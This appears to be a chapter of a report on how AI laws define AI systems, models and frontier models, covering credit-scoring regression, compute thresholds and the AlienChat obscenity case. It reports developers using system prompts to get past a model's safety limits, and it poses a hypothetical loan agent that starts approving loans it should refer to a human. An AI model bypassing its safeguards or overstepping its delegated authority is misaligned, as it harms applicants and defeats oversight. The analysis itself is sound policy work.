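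A system falls into the fourth group, and so outside the definition, if a "basic statistical learning rule" could match its performance, even if the system technically uses machine learning. Read literally, this exempts a neural network that forecasts no better than an average, so a developer's model could fall outside the Act because it performs poorly. For the first group, the Commission suggests that long-established use is a sign of basic data processing. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' response, *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), calls this reasoning "bizarre" and objects that how long a system has been in use should be irrelevant.

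### The dispute over paragraph 42

Most of the argument about the guidelines concerns one paragraph and one technique. Logistic regression turns facts about a loan applicant into a probability of default. It multiplies each fact by a weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

P(default) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The x's are the facts, such as income and missed payments. A computer finds the weights w and the constant b by fitting the formula to past loans. Banks have used the method for decades. European banking and credit associations issued EBF's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024) in January 2024, a month after the political agreement on the Act. It described credit scores as mostly the product of simple statistical techniques such as logistic regression and decision trees. The associations did not want the definition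 to disrupt this kind of scoring.

Paragraph 42 excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that "accelerate and approximate" well-established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". The wording could mean either that regression itself is outside the definition or that only systems that speed up regression are. The Commission explains that "those models" have the capacity to infer but "do not transcend 'basic data processing'".

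Recital 12 seems to rule that explanation out. It says the capacity to infer "transcends basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling", so any model with that capacity does more than basic data processing. The guidelines also contradict themselves. They define basic data processing as involving no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage, but finding weights from past loans fits their description of supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known answers. Their example of supervised learning is a spam filter, which can be built with logistic regression. Poretschkin adds that fitting a regression is an optimisation problem, but so is training any other machine-learning model, and neither normally involves speeding up an older optimisation method.

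The muddle probably reflects a disagreement inside the Commission. *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported in December that the Commission had told member states it considered these techniques to be AI. Two months later, *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that a dispute between Commission departments over logistic regression had delayed the guidelines. The guidelines came out the day after that article. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's association, claims some credit for moving the Commission towards a narrower interpretation.

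The banks got less than they had asked for through their association, AFME, which wanted both regression and decision trees to count as basic data processing. AFME argued that people choose the variables, that identical inputs always give identical outputs, that the model stays fixed after release, and that anyone can see how it works. Two of these arguments are too broad because they also apply to a large neural network with frozen weights, which stays fixed and gives the same output for the same input unless somebody adds randomness. Transparency is a better reason for lighter rules, but Article 3(1) contains no transparency test.

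According to CEPS, many other respondents to the consultation also wanted regression excluded, while some warned that developers would relabel AI as traditional software to avoid scrutiny. Industry organisations, AI providers and deployers made up 47.2% of respondents and ordinary citizens only 5.74%, so the balance of responses is a poor guide to public opinion.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues that logistic regression still falls within the definition. It reads paragraph 42 as mentioning regression only in the context of improving optimisation, and paragraph 45 as confirming this by contrasting improvements in computational performance with "adjustments of their decision making models". On this reading, the exclusion does not cover a regression that helps decide who gets a public benefit, because that involves adjusting a decision-making model. The argument from paragraph 42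 is strong, but the one from paragraph 45 is weaker, because that paragraph is about automatic self-adjustments and a bank's regression usually doesn't adjust itself once it is in use. The Council's appeal to Recital 12 doesn't depend on paragraph 45. The recital mentions learning, reasoning *or* modelling, and regression does at least one of them.

The question still appears to be open in December 2026, with no known ruling from the Court of Justice and no revised version of paragraph 42. The Commission kept the disputed sentences when it adopted the final text in July 2025. Its proposal for the Digital Omnibus left the definition of an AI system unchanged, which the Luxembourg bankers' association ABBL called a major source of uncertainty. In April 2026 the German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026) reported that some national authorities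 were having difficulty with interpretation, and that there were signs the Commission's AI Office might be reconsidering. In June the German actuaries' association, DAV (2026), still saw considerable room for interpretation.

Even the Commission's more recent work is inconsistent about what counts as AI. AFME's *Stakeholder Consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), a July response to draft guidance on high-risk systems, criticizes the draft for discussing a calculator of weighted average grades as a candidate for an exemption, which a program needs only if it is an AI system.

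### Five levels of inference

Poretschkin replaces the yes-or-no question with a scale. At each successive level, the data does more to shape the rule that turns inputs into outputs.

| Level | What the data determine | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0: fixed mapping | Nothing, because people write the whole rule | Hand-coded rules, simple averages |
| 1: parametric adaptation | The numbers in a formula whose form people chose | Linear and logistic regression |
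| 2: structural selection | Which of several ready-made structures to use | Regression with automatic selection of variables |
| 3a: explicit construction | The structure itself, in a form people can read | Decision trees, rule learning |
| 3b: implicit construction | The structure itself, through similarities between cases | Nearest-neighbour methods |
| 4: representational construction | The features that describe each case, as well as the rule | Deep neural networks, large language models |

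At level 1, Brook's analysts might decide that income and missed payments should count, and a computer would calculate how much weight to give each. At level 2, the computer would also choose the variables from a list of thirty. At level 3, it might find that missed payments matter mainly below a certain income, a pattern nobody specified. At level 4, it could work from raw bank transactions and form its own categories of spending behaviour.

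Poretschkin considers level 0 certainly outside the Act's definition, levels 3 and 4 inside it, and levels 1 and 2 unclear. If paragraph 42 excludes regression, the boundary is somewhere above level 1. If fitting a formula to data already counts as deriving a model from data, the boundary is between levels 0 and 1. The scale covers only systems that learn from data, so expert systems, whose rules all come from people, do not properly fit on it, although Recital 12 counts them as AI.

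### Two scorecards, step by step

To try out the scale, Poretschkin built two credit scorecards from a public set of 150,000 borrower records. Each record lists ten features of the borrower and whether the borrower later fell more than 90 days behind on a payment. Both scorecards leave out age and number of dependents on ethical grounds, and both end in a logistic regression. They differ in how much of the work before the regression a person did.

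| Step | Semi-automated scorecard | Manual scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the data | By hand | By hand |
| Cut each feature into bands | A decision tree finds the cut points (level 3a) | An analyst sets the cut points (level 0) |
| Encode each band as a number | Fixed formula | Fixed formula |
| Choose the features | An algorithm adds them one at a time (level 2) | An analyst keeps those above a set threshold |
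| Fit the weights | Logistic regression (level 1) | Logistic regression (level 1) |
| Convert the result into points | Fixed formula | Fixed formula |
| Whole workflow | Level 3a | Level 1 |

The second step matters most. In the semi-automated version, the tree tests possible cuts in a variable such as monthly income, keeps the one that best separates defaulters from everyone else, then repeats this inside each part. People require each band to hold at least 5% of borrowers and the risk to move in one direction as income rises. Within those limits, the bands are derived from the data, which produced eight for income, with boundaries such as 3,332.5 and 3,920.5. In the manual version, an analyst looked at tables of default rates and chose five income bands with round boundaries such as 3,000 and 5,000.

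Both versions then give each band a "weight of evidence". This is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the band's share of all non-defaulters to its share of all defaulters. In the analyst's first tables, the lowest income band held about 13.1% of non-defaulters and 17.6% of defaulters, which gives ln(0.131 / 0.176), or about −0.30. A negative number means the band holds a larger share of defaulters than of non-defaulters.

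In the fourth step, the algorithm keeps adding whichever feature most improves the model's accuracy until the improvement falls below 0.002. The regression then fits the weights, and a final formula scales the result so that every additional 20 points doubles the odds that a borrower will not default.

The two scorecards perform almost identically. On a standard measure of how well a model ranks defaulters below other borrowers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they score 0.8517 and 0.8502. An applicant with a monthly income of 4,800 and one payment 30 to 59 days late gets −14 points for those two facts on the semi-automated card and −16 on the manual one. If the law draws the line at level 3, only the semi-automated card counts as an AI system.

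Poretschkin concludes that a regulator has to examine the whole workflow, because looking only at the final regression would put both cards at level 1. The overall grades assume that the component with the highest level sets the level of the whole, which seems reasonable but comes from the paper, not from the Act. The manual card's grade is also open to question, because the analyst kept every feature whose predictive value passed a threshold of 0.02. That arguably makes the feature selection there data-driven too, which would put the card at level 2.

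Human intervention can lower the grade. The workflow stays at level 3a if an analyst merges two of the tree's bands because they earn the same points, but the binning falls to level 0 if the analyst discards the tree's cut points and sets new ones, since the tree then contributes nothing. A bank that wanted to avoid the Act could therefore pay someone to redraw the bands in round numbers, with little effect on who gets a loan. This resembles the relabelling that some respondents warned the Commission about.

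### What the bank would owe

Suppose Cairn, the bank, builds its scorecard itself and so is both provider and deployer. The Act imposes no duties for most AI systems, but it lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. If the line falls at level 1, both scorecards are AI systems, and Cairn owes high-risk duties for whichever it uses. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) lists risk management, data governance, transparency, human oversight and registration in an EU database among these duties. They start on 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. If the line falls at level 3, Cairn owes these duties for the semi-automated scorecard but not for the manual one.

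Cairn would still be regulated in the second case. Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* explains that the Act adds to data-protection and financial rules that apply anyway. The German Banking Industry Committee relies on this overlap to argue that including regression would duplicate existing controls on models. It concedes that regression can be part of an AI system when other components shape the decision, for example by selecting or generating features in ways that fixed rules don't fully determine. That concession might well cover the semi-automated card.

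A simple method can still treat people unfairly. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) tested several models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. A logistic regression that used no sensitive attributes gave a disparate-impact ratio of 0.67 for a marginalised group, where 1 means the group received favourable outcomes at the same rate as others. A neural network was more accurate, but its ratio was 0.58. Reweighting the training examples raised the ratio to 0.85 and slightly reduced accuracy. These results support the banks' claim that complex models bring more risk, but they also suggest that a line at level 3 would exempt some scorecards with a serious problem that is fairly easy to fix.

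In March 2026 the European Central Bank (2026) issued an opinion on the Digital Omnibus that offers an alternative. According to a summary by the consultancy iason, it would clarify that linear and logistic regression in credit scoring should generally not count as high-risk. AFME requests the same change as a fallback. This would give the banks most of what they want without requiring a strained reading of "infers", and a regression used for another high-risk purpose could still be AI. It would also remove the high-risk duties from scorecards like the one Alcarva tested.

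### A benefit rule, a decision tree and a language model

A benefits program might refuse housing support to anyone whose recorded income exceeded a limit in any month of the past year, using a rule that officials wrote and programmers coded. It would refuse every fruit picker whose August earnings exceeded the limit, even if they earned most of their year's income in that month. The Act lists eligibility for essential public benefits as a high-risk use, but this program is at level 0, so the high-risk duties do not apply. The same definition governs the Act's prohibitions, so the ban on social scoring by AI does not cover a social score calculated entirely from hand-written point rules.

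Exclusion also affects what the public can find out. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reviews research on algorithm registers, which are public databases of the software that authorities use. Soizic Pénicaud and the group IA Ciudadana, who counted 34 registers in the EU in a 2025 survey, warned that excluding rule-based automation would drop deterministic scoring and eligibility systems from the EU's high-risk database and from any national register that copies the Act's definition. A recent proposal for a German national register copies that definition, so the housing program would be missing from that register as well as from the EU database.

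A wider definition would not be enough to fill the registers. Peljto and colleagues also cite one study in which more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing, and another in which the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers left out sensitive uses such as detecting welfare fraud. One work they review proposes registering the whole decision-making system, whatever technique it uses. Canada's directive on automated decisions takes a similar approach and would cover the housing program if a Canadian federal body ran it.

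A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If a computer learned the questions from past cases, the tree is at level 3a and probably inside the Act. AFME asked the Commission to add trees to its exclusions, but the Commission did not. Poretschkin allows an exception for very small trees. If a tree has only one cut, at a whole number between 1 and 99, the computer is just choosing among 99 known options, which is closer to level 2. If a committee wrote the same questions itself, the tree would be at level 0, even though it would give every applicant the same result as the learned tree. An inspector would need the development records to tell the two apart.

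A large language model is at level 4 because it learns its own internal features along with the rule that uses them. The Commission names language models that predict the next piece of text as an example of AI, and they count as AI under either reading of paragraph 42. A developer can't take such a model outside the definition by freezing its weights or surrounding it with hand-written rules. Alder's model would still be inside the definition even if the banks won every exclusion they have asked for.

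Whether a system can infer does not depend on how powerful it is. A chess program of the kind the Act excludes beat the world champion in 1997, while a simple spam filter that learned from examples counts as AI. In principle, a very capable system could fall outside the Act if people had written all of its rules, although developers do not build today's most advanced models that way.

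## AI model and AI system: dividing duties between developers and those who build on their models

Even if Brook's loan-scoring product counts as an AI system, it may be unclear who has to deal with its faults. Suppose Brook builds a new version on Alder's language model, and this version gives lower scores to applicants whose letters contain mistakes typical of people writing in a second language. The bias comes from the text on which Alder trained the model. Brook can detect the bias by testing the product, but if Brook only sends requests to a model on Alder's servers, it cannot inspect the training data or change the parameters. A law that regulates only AI systems would still make Brook responsible for the fault, because Brook put the product on the market. A law that also regulates AI models can require Alder to document, test or repair the model.

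One can reasonably argue that the law should place no duties on Alder. Brook knows that its product scores loan applications and can decide not to sell it, while Alder cannot test its model for every product someone might build on it. The largest AI developers made much the same argument in Brussels, and an early draft of the EU AI Act took that approach.

### How general-purpose AI entered the AI Act

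The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not mention general-purpose AI. Its main duties applied to high-risk systems, and a system's risk class depended mostly on the purpose its provider intended. A language model can write a poem or assess a borrower, so its maker could truthfully say it had no particular purpose in mind. The subtitle of *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) compares fitting such systems into the Act to "trying to fit a square peg into a round hole".

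General-purpose AI first appeared in a draft that the Council's Slovenian presidency circulated in November 2021 to exclude it from the law. Later versions gave developers more duties.

| Text | Term | What the maker owed |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | None | Nothing, unless the maker itself intended a high-risk purpose |
| Council presidency draft, November 2021 | General-purpose AI system | Nothing; whoever gave the system a high-risk purpose became its provider |
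| Council position, December 2022 | General-purpose AI system | The high-risk requirements, in a form the Commission would adapt later, if the system might have high-risk uses; information for firms building on it |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Foundation model | Risk reduction, data governance, testing, documentation and registration; for generative models, also safeguards against illegal content and a summary of copyrighted training data |
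| Final Act, 2024 | General-purpose AI model | Technical documentation, information for firms building on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content |

Under the Council's 2022 position, a maker could escape every duty by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith. The position also treated the model as a system, so Alder might have had to meet requirements written for finished products, such as human oversight, for a component that nobody was yet using for any particular purpose.

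Parliament moved the duties to the model. Its list of properties that a foundation model should have included "corrigibility", which alignment researchers use to mean that an AI does not resist correction or shutdown. Parliament did not define the word and may have meant only that errors should be easy to fix. The final duties for models do not include it. In the United States, California's SB 53 defines a foundation model in almost the same way as Parliament did.

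The lobbying was mostly about which firms should bear the duties. OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although customers could put its capabilities to high-risk uses. Microsoft and Google also wanted the strictest duties to fall on firms that chose such a use. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, campaigned to include general-purpose AI. In an April 2023 brief signed by more than fifty experts, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warned against letting developers escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer.

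The last dispute came in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct that would initially carry no sanctions. Two European developers, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, had lobbied against strict rules for models. The political agreement in December kept binding duties but made them light for most models. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if a model's training used more than 10^25 operations.

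### What the laboratory owes the firm downstream

Under the final Act, Alder must give Brook documentation that should help it understand the model's capabilities and limits. If the model is an ordinary general-purpose model, Alder does not have to remove the bias against second-language writers, and Brook is still responsible for the loan product under the rules for high-risk systems. If Alder releases the model under a free and open-source licence and it does not pose systemic risk, Alder does not have to provide Brook with the documentation either. Brook could then examine the parameters itself, but that is a poor substitute for knowing what was in the training data.

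The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also cover supply chains that begin outside Europe. Suppose Alder supplies its model to Brook outside the Union, and Brook builds it into a system that it sells in the Union. Alder then normally becomes the provider of the model. But if Alder has clearly and unequivocally ruled out use of the model on the Union market, Brook becomes the provider of both the model and the system. Brook would then have to produce technical documentation and a summary of training content for a model it did not help train. Without this rule, nobody would owe the model duties, but the rule assigns them to the firm that has less information about the model. In practice, Brook would probably buy a different model.

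A laboratory that puts its own model into its own product owes both sets of duties. It is responsible wherever the line between model and system falls, though the line affects which paperwork covers which part.

### The definition and the 10^23 test

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be integrated into a variety of other systems or applications. The definition applies regardless of how the developer releases the model.

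None of this sets a numerical threshold, so the Commission added an indicative test in July 2025. The Commission expects a model to count if its training compute exceeds 10^23 operations and it can either generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission singles out language because it believes no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities.

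The number comes from a recital that treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general. A common rule of thumb connects the two:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with a billion parameters, 10^23 operations correspond to about 17 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, records that an earlier working paper had set the threshold at 10^22. The Commission raised it because several of its example models below 10^23 came from universities and research non-profits, and it did not consider these representative of the models the Act should cover. This tenfold change in a non-binding document took a group of small models out of the expected scope without changing the Act's text. In May 2026 the Commission's publication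 page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still offered only the July 2025 version.

The test can give the wrong answer in both directions, and the Commission allows exceptions for both. A model that passes but can do only a narrow set of tasks is not general-purpose, and a model that fails but is in fact general is. (The wording of the first exception is unfortunate, since it literally concerns "a general-purpose AI model" that "is not a general-purpose AI model".)

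A chatbot model is the easy case. If Alder trains one on a broad range of text with 10^24 operations, the model passes the test, and the breadth of its training data suggests that it really is general.

A speech transcriber trained with the same compute also passes, because it generates text. But if transcribing is all it can do well, it falls under the first exception and is not a general-purpose AI model. The Commission also excludes models that only read text aloud, sharpen images or compose music. A chatbot model that can also transcribe speech still meets the definition.

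The Commission does not discuss protein models, but its example of a model of weather or physical systems is close. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. It falls outside the definition because it does one kind of task and generates no language, images or video. ESM3, released by EvolutionaryScale in 2024, is a slightly harder case. The company reported using more than 10^24 operations to train it, and it can write new protein sequences. Since the Commission counts computer code as text, a lawyer could argue that protein sequences, which are strings of letters, are text too. ESM3 would probably still be too narrow to meet the definition.

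That result follows from the definition, but it may not reflect the danger. Biosecurity researchers worry that protein-design models could help someone make a toxin, even though the models are narrow. A developer of such a model owes none of the Act's duties for general-purpose models, whatever its training compute. A robot-control model that outputs only movements would also fail the indicative test. It could still qualify as a general-purpose model under the second exception, but somebody would first have to show that it was general.

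### A word that changed meaning

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model without defining "AI model". One of its recitals explains only that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. Sun and colleagues found that other sources also define AI models less often than AI systems. They screened 896 academic records, kept 37 studies, and manually collected more than 80 definitions from official and similar documents. Across both searches, they counted 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms and 43 of AI models.

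They trace much of the confusion to the OECD, whose idea of a model changed between 2019 and 2024. In 2019, a model was a representation of the world outside the system, like a map. A separate part, the "operational logic", used the model to turn inputs into recommendations or decisions, as a driver uses a map to choose a route. In 2022 the OECD merged the two under the name "AI model". Its diagram put the model where the operational logic had been, but its written definition still described a representation. By 2024 the OECD was describing a model in several ways in one document, including as a core component that makes inferences, as a representation, and as any function from inputs to outputs.

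The meaning of "model" changed because of large language models. Developers use them to carry out tasks, and people still call them models even though fine-tuning makes them represent their training text less faithfully. The OECD could leave the term loosely defined because its definition of an AI system "intentionally does not address the issue of liability", as it noted in 2024. But the EU then wrote a law that gives model providers and system providers different duties.

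It is less certain how far the OECD is to blame for the confusion. The Act took its definition of a system from the OECD, but it does not define a model, and that omission seems at least as important as the OECD's influence. California's SB 53 went further and merged the two ideas by using its version of the OECD's definition of an AI system to define an "artificial intelligence model". This may matter little for deciding which firms the law covers, since that depends on training compute. It could matter more when a developer has to decide whether its safety framework should cover only the model or also the software around it.

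Companies also use the word "model" loosely. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but a "system card" for GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes safety filters that are part of the product rather than the model.

### Drawing the line at the trained parameters

For today's neural networks, Sun and colleagues propose a narrow definition of a model as the trained parameters plus the architecture needed to run them. A system is one or more models, an interface that connects them to an environment, and the configuration that combines these parts. The test for where a component belongs is whether it is made of trained parameters. The table applies this test to parts that Brook's product might have.

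| Part | What it does | Side of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | Turn an input into an output | Model |
| Fine-tuning adapter | Adds a small set of trained numbers to a frozen model | Model |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions in ordinary language | System |
| Retrieval | Finds relevant documents and adds them to the input | System |
| Temperature | Sets how much randomness goes into the choice of words | System |
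| Hand-written filter | Blocks inputs or outputs that match a list | System |
| Trained filter | Blocks what a second, trained classifier flags | Disputed |
| Agent software | Gives the model memory, planning steps and tools | System |

Sun and colleagues do not classify the trained filter consistently. They allow that it may be part of the model because it has trained parameters, but in discussing the EU they call output filters system-level components. Another of their rules helps here, since it treats several trained parts as one model only if they work together on a single inference and cannot do that job alone. A trained filter can classify text without Alder's model, so it seems best to treat it as a second model within the same system.

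The distinction between model and system is useful when something has to be fixed. If Brook's retrieval database contains an applicant's old address, Brook can delete it. If the address was in Alder's training data, deleting the record may not remove its effect on the model's parameters. In 2023 Italy's data-protection authority temporarily restricted ChatGPT, partly over the personal data used in training. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures and user controls, but did not say publicly whether it had removed or isolated the personal data already used in training. The order applied to the system, but part of the problem was in the model. Because OpenAI ran both, it was clear which company to ask about either one.

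A developer that wanted to avoid work could also use the narrow definition to claim that its filters and prompts were somebody else's responsibility. Sun and colleagues reject that reading, arguing that anyone whose product contains a model should keep the model provider's duties, however much software comes with it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also lists filters and staged access among the ways a provider can reduce systemic risk. But these protections work only while Alder controls access. If Alder publishes the weights, Brook can run the model without the filters.

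### AlienChat

A criminal case in Shanghai shows why the line between a model and the software around it can matter. In 2023, two developers built AlienChat, a companionship app, on a language model from abroad. Its paying users had sexually explicit conversations with it. In September 2025, a district court convicted the developers of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months.

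The defence blamed the model, which the developers had not built. The South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) reports their lawyer's claim that foreign models of the time were prone to such output. The court placed the fault in the system, finding that the developers had written and modified system prompts to get past the model's ethical limits. One prompt stated that explicit sexual content was to be expected, which makes it hard to present the app as a neutral channel. Examiners classed 3,618 of 12,495 sampled chats (about 29%) as obscene. Those chats involved 141 of the 150 paying users in the sample (Yangtse Evening News [扬子晚报], *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变*, 2026), so a few users steering the conversation could not have produced that pattern.

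On 3 December 2026 an appeal court upheld both sentences but changed the offence to producing *and disseminating* obscene material. Prosecutors had charged the developers with dissemination, but the trial court convicted them of production instead, largely because of the prompts, according to 刘 (2026), in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, a Beijing News report. A production conviction treats the firm that configured the model as the source of the content, rather than as a distributor of what someone else's model generates.

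A court in Yuyao, in eastern China, reached a similar result in a case that became public in October 2026. Six people had used system prompts and other techniques to break a model's safety limits, then sold text and images. They argued that users chose the characters and typed the requests. According to the Legal Daily (法治日报) report *训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), the court answered that users acted only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had "substantive control" over the output. Both courts described the defendants as having "trained" a model into a tool for pornography. On the technical definition, writing a system prompt is not training, because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. If a statute imposed duties on whoever trains a model, this loose usage could put a duty on the wrong firm.

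Sun and colleagues, who wrote before the appeal verdict, argue that their definitions would lead to the same conclusion as the trial court, because the developers changed the system but not the model. The developers did change only the system, but that doesn't prove the change caused the output. If the model would have produced the same chats with a neutral prompt, the defence's argument has some merit. Running the same conversations with and without the developers' prompt could test this. Even then, guilt would depend on intent and on the offence, which a definition of "model" cannot determine. Because both defendants came from the app, the case does not settle what duties the laboratory behind the model might have.

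### Where the line gives no answer

Sun and colleagues are unsure whether the tools an agent can use, or the data a retrieval system consults, are always part of the system. If Brook's agent looks up an applicant in a public register, the register influences the score, but it would be odd to make Brook the register's provider. Sun and colleagues also leave open when changing a model creates a new one, which determines whether whoever changed it takes on a provider's duties. Even replacing one of the fixed formulas inside a network, without changing the weights, might or might not create a new model.

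They suggest that providers state in their documentation where the model ends. Brook would then know what it was getting, but Alder could set that boundary where its own duties were lightest, unless a regulator could challenge the choice.

Agents are the hardest case for alignment. Suppose Brook gives Alder's model a memory for saving notes between tasks. After three months of notes, the agent starts approving loans that it should refer to a human. The model's parameters have not changed, so under the proposed dividing line the change happened in Brook's system, but a different model with the same notes might have behaved well. Alder could have tested the model alone thoroughly without finding the problem. Brook could test the whole agent but cannot see how Alder trained the model. Unless a law requires one of them to test the combination and the other to help, both can meet their duties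 without anyone finding the fault.

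## Frontier and systemic-risk models: definitions by training compute

Most laws that require AI laboratories to manage severe dangers from their models apply only to the most powerful models, which they identify mainly by training compute. The EU AI Act calls these general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" and sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. The US state laws use the term "frontier model" and a threshold of 10^26.

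### Why lawmakers count operations

A model is dangerous because of what it can do, but Alder can't be certain what its model will be able to do until after training, and perhaps not for some time after that. Alder knows roughly how much computation training will take, because a large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months and the total has to be planned in advance. It can also track the total during the run.

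In the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the compute a person "intends to use" as well as the compute already used. Alder can therefore come under the law on the first day of a training run, before the model is useful. The federal FRONTIER Act bill does not mention intended use, so Alder could argue that it is not a frontier developer until the compute it has used passes 10^26 operations.

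Compute has also tracked capability fairly well. Epoch AI, a research group, fitted curves relating training compute to scores on standard tests, then used them to estimate models' compute from their scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, which differed by a factor of about fifty. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That error is too large to settle borderline cases, but the result suggests that a compute threshold will usually separate strong models from weak ones of the same period.

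### Working out the number

The rule of thumb for training compute, 6 × parameters × training tokens, comes from counting the arithmetic operations. When a model reads one token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

| Model | Calculation | Training compute | EU line, 10^25 | US line, 10^26 |
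|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 6.3 × 10^24 | Under | Under |
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 3.6 × 10^25 | Over | Under |
| 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) | 1.2 × 10^26 | Over | Over |

Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, is close to the middle row. Epoch AI puts it at 3.8 × 10^25.

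A training run can cross a compute threshold long before it ends. The 400-billion-parameter model would pass 10^25 operations after about 4.2 trillion tokens, little more than a quarter of the way through. Alder could also keep the trillion-parameter model below 10^26 by stopping at 16 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion. That would leave only 4 × 10^24 operations for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which California and the federal bill count toward the total.

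The formula is for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network, and for those only the active parameters count. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula then gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model far above the EU threshold.

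Alder can check its figure by multiplying the number of chips by the useful operations each performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds. With 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a run reaches 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

### From an executive order to three state laws

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI introduced the 10^26 threshold, above which developers had to report to the federal government. No model on the market had reached it, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 article by the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank. The order used the figure as a stopgap until the Commerce Department defined the technical conditions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but legislators kept using the number.

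| Rule | Status | Line | Effect of crossing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 | Revoked | Over 10^26 | Reports to the federal government |
| EU AI Act | Law | Over 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk, which the provider may contest |
| California SB 53 | Law | Over 10^26 | Frontier model |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, amended March 2026 | Over 10^26 | Frontier model |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, effective 1 January 2027 | Over 10^26 | Frontier model |
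| South Korea's AI Basic Act and decree | Law | At least 10^26 | "High-performance AI" with safety duties |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | Over 10^26 | Frontier model |

New York's original text also covered distilled models. The legislature removed them in the March 2026 amendments, which brought the law into line with California's.

South Korea sets its compute threshold in the enforcement decree, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law-firm summary. The Act and the decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, from the US government's International Trade Administration. The threshold still appears to be current, since the main changes in a decree amendment planned for July concerned public procurement and people who have difficulty using AI, as described in the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).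 The details of the safety duty were less settled. The ministry had only a draft notice on how developers should carry it out when an industry group, the Business Software Alliance, asked for a postponement on 24 August in its *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026).

### A presumption that the provider may contest

Under the EU AI Act, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

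Suppose Alder trains the 400-billion-parameter model. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining frontier model* that Alder must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold. Alder can then try to show that the model is weaker than the most advanced ones, perhaps because the training went badly. If the Commission agrees, Alder has only the ordinary duties for general-purpose models. Otherwise it must also evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

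This puts the burden of proof on the firm that knows the model best. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations if its capabilities are equivalent, so staying below the threshold does not guarantee an exemption. California has neither procedure. An inefficiently trained model that used 1.2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier model there even if free models from the previous year outperform it, while a highly capable model that used 9 × 10^25 operations is not.

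But measuring a model against the most advanced ones means that Alder's case for an exemption improves whenever a competitor releases a better model, even though Alder's own model is as dangerous as before.

### A fixed line while training runs grow

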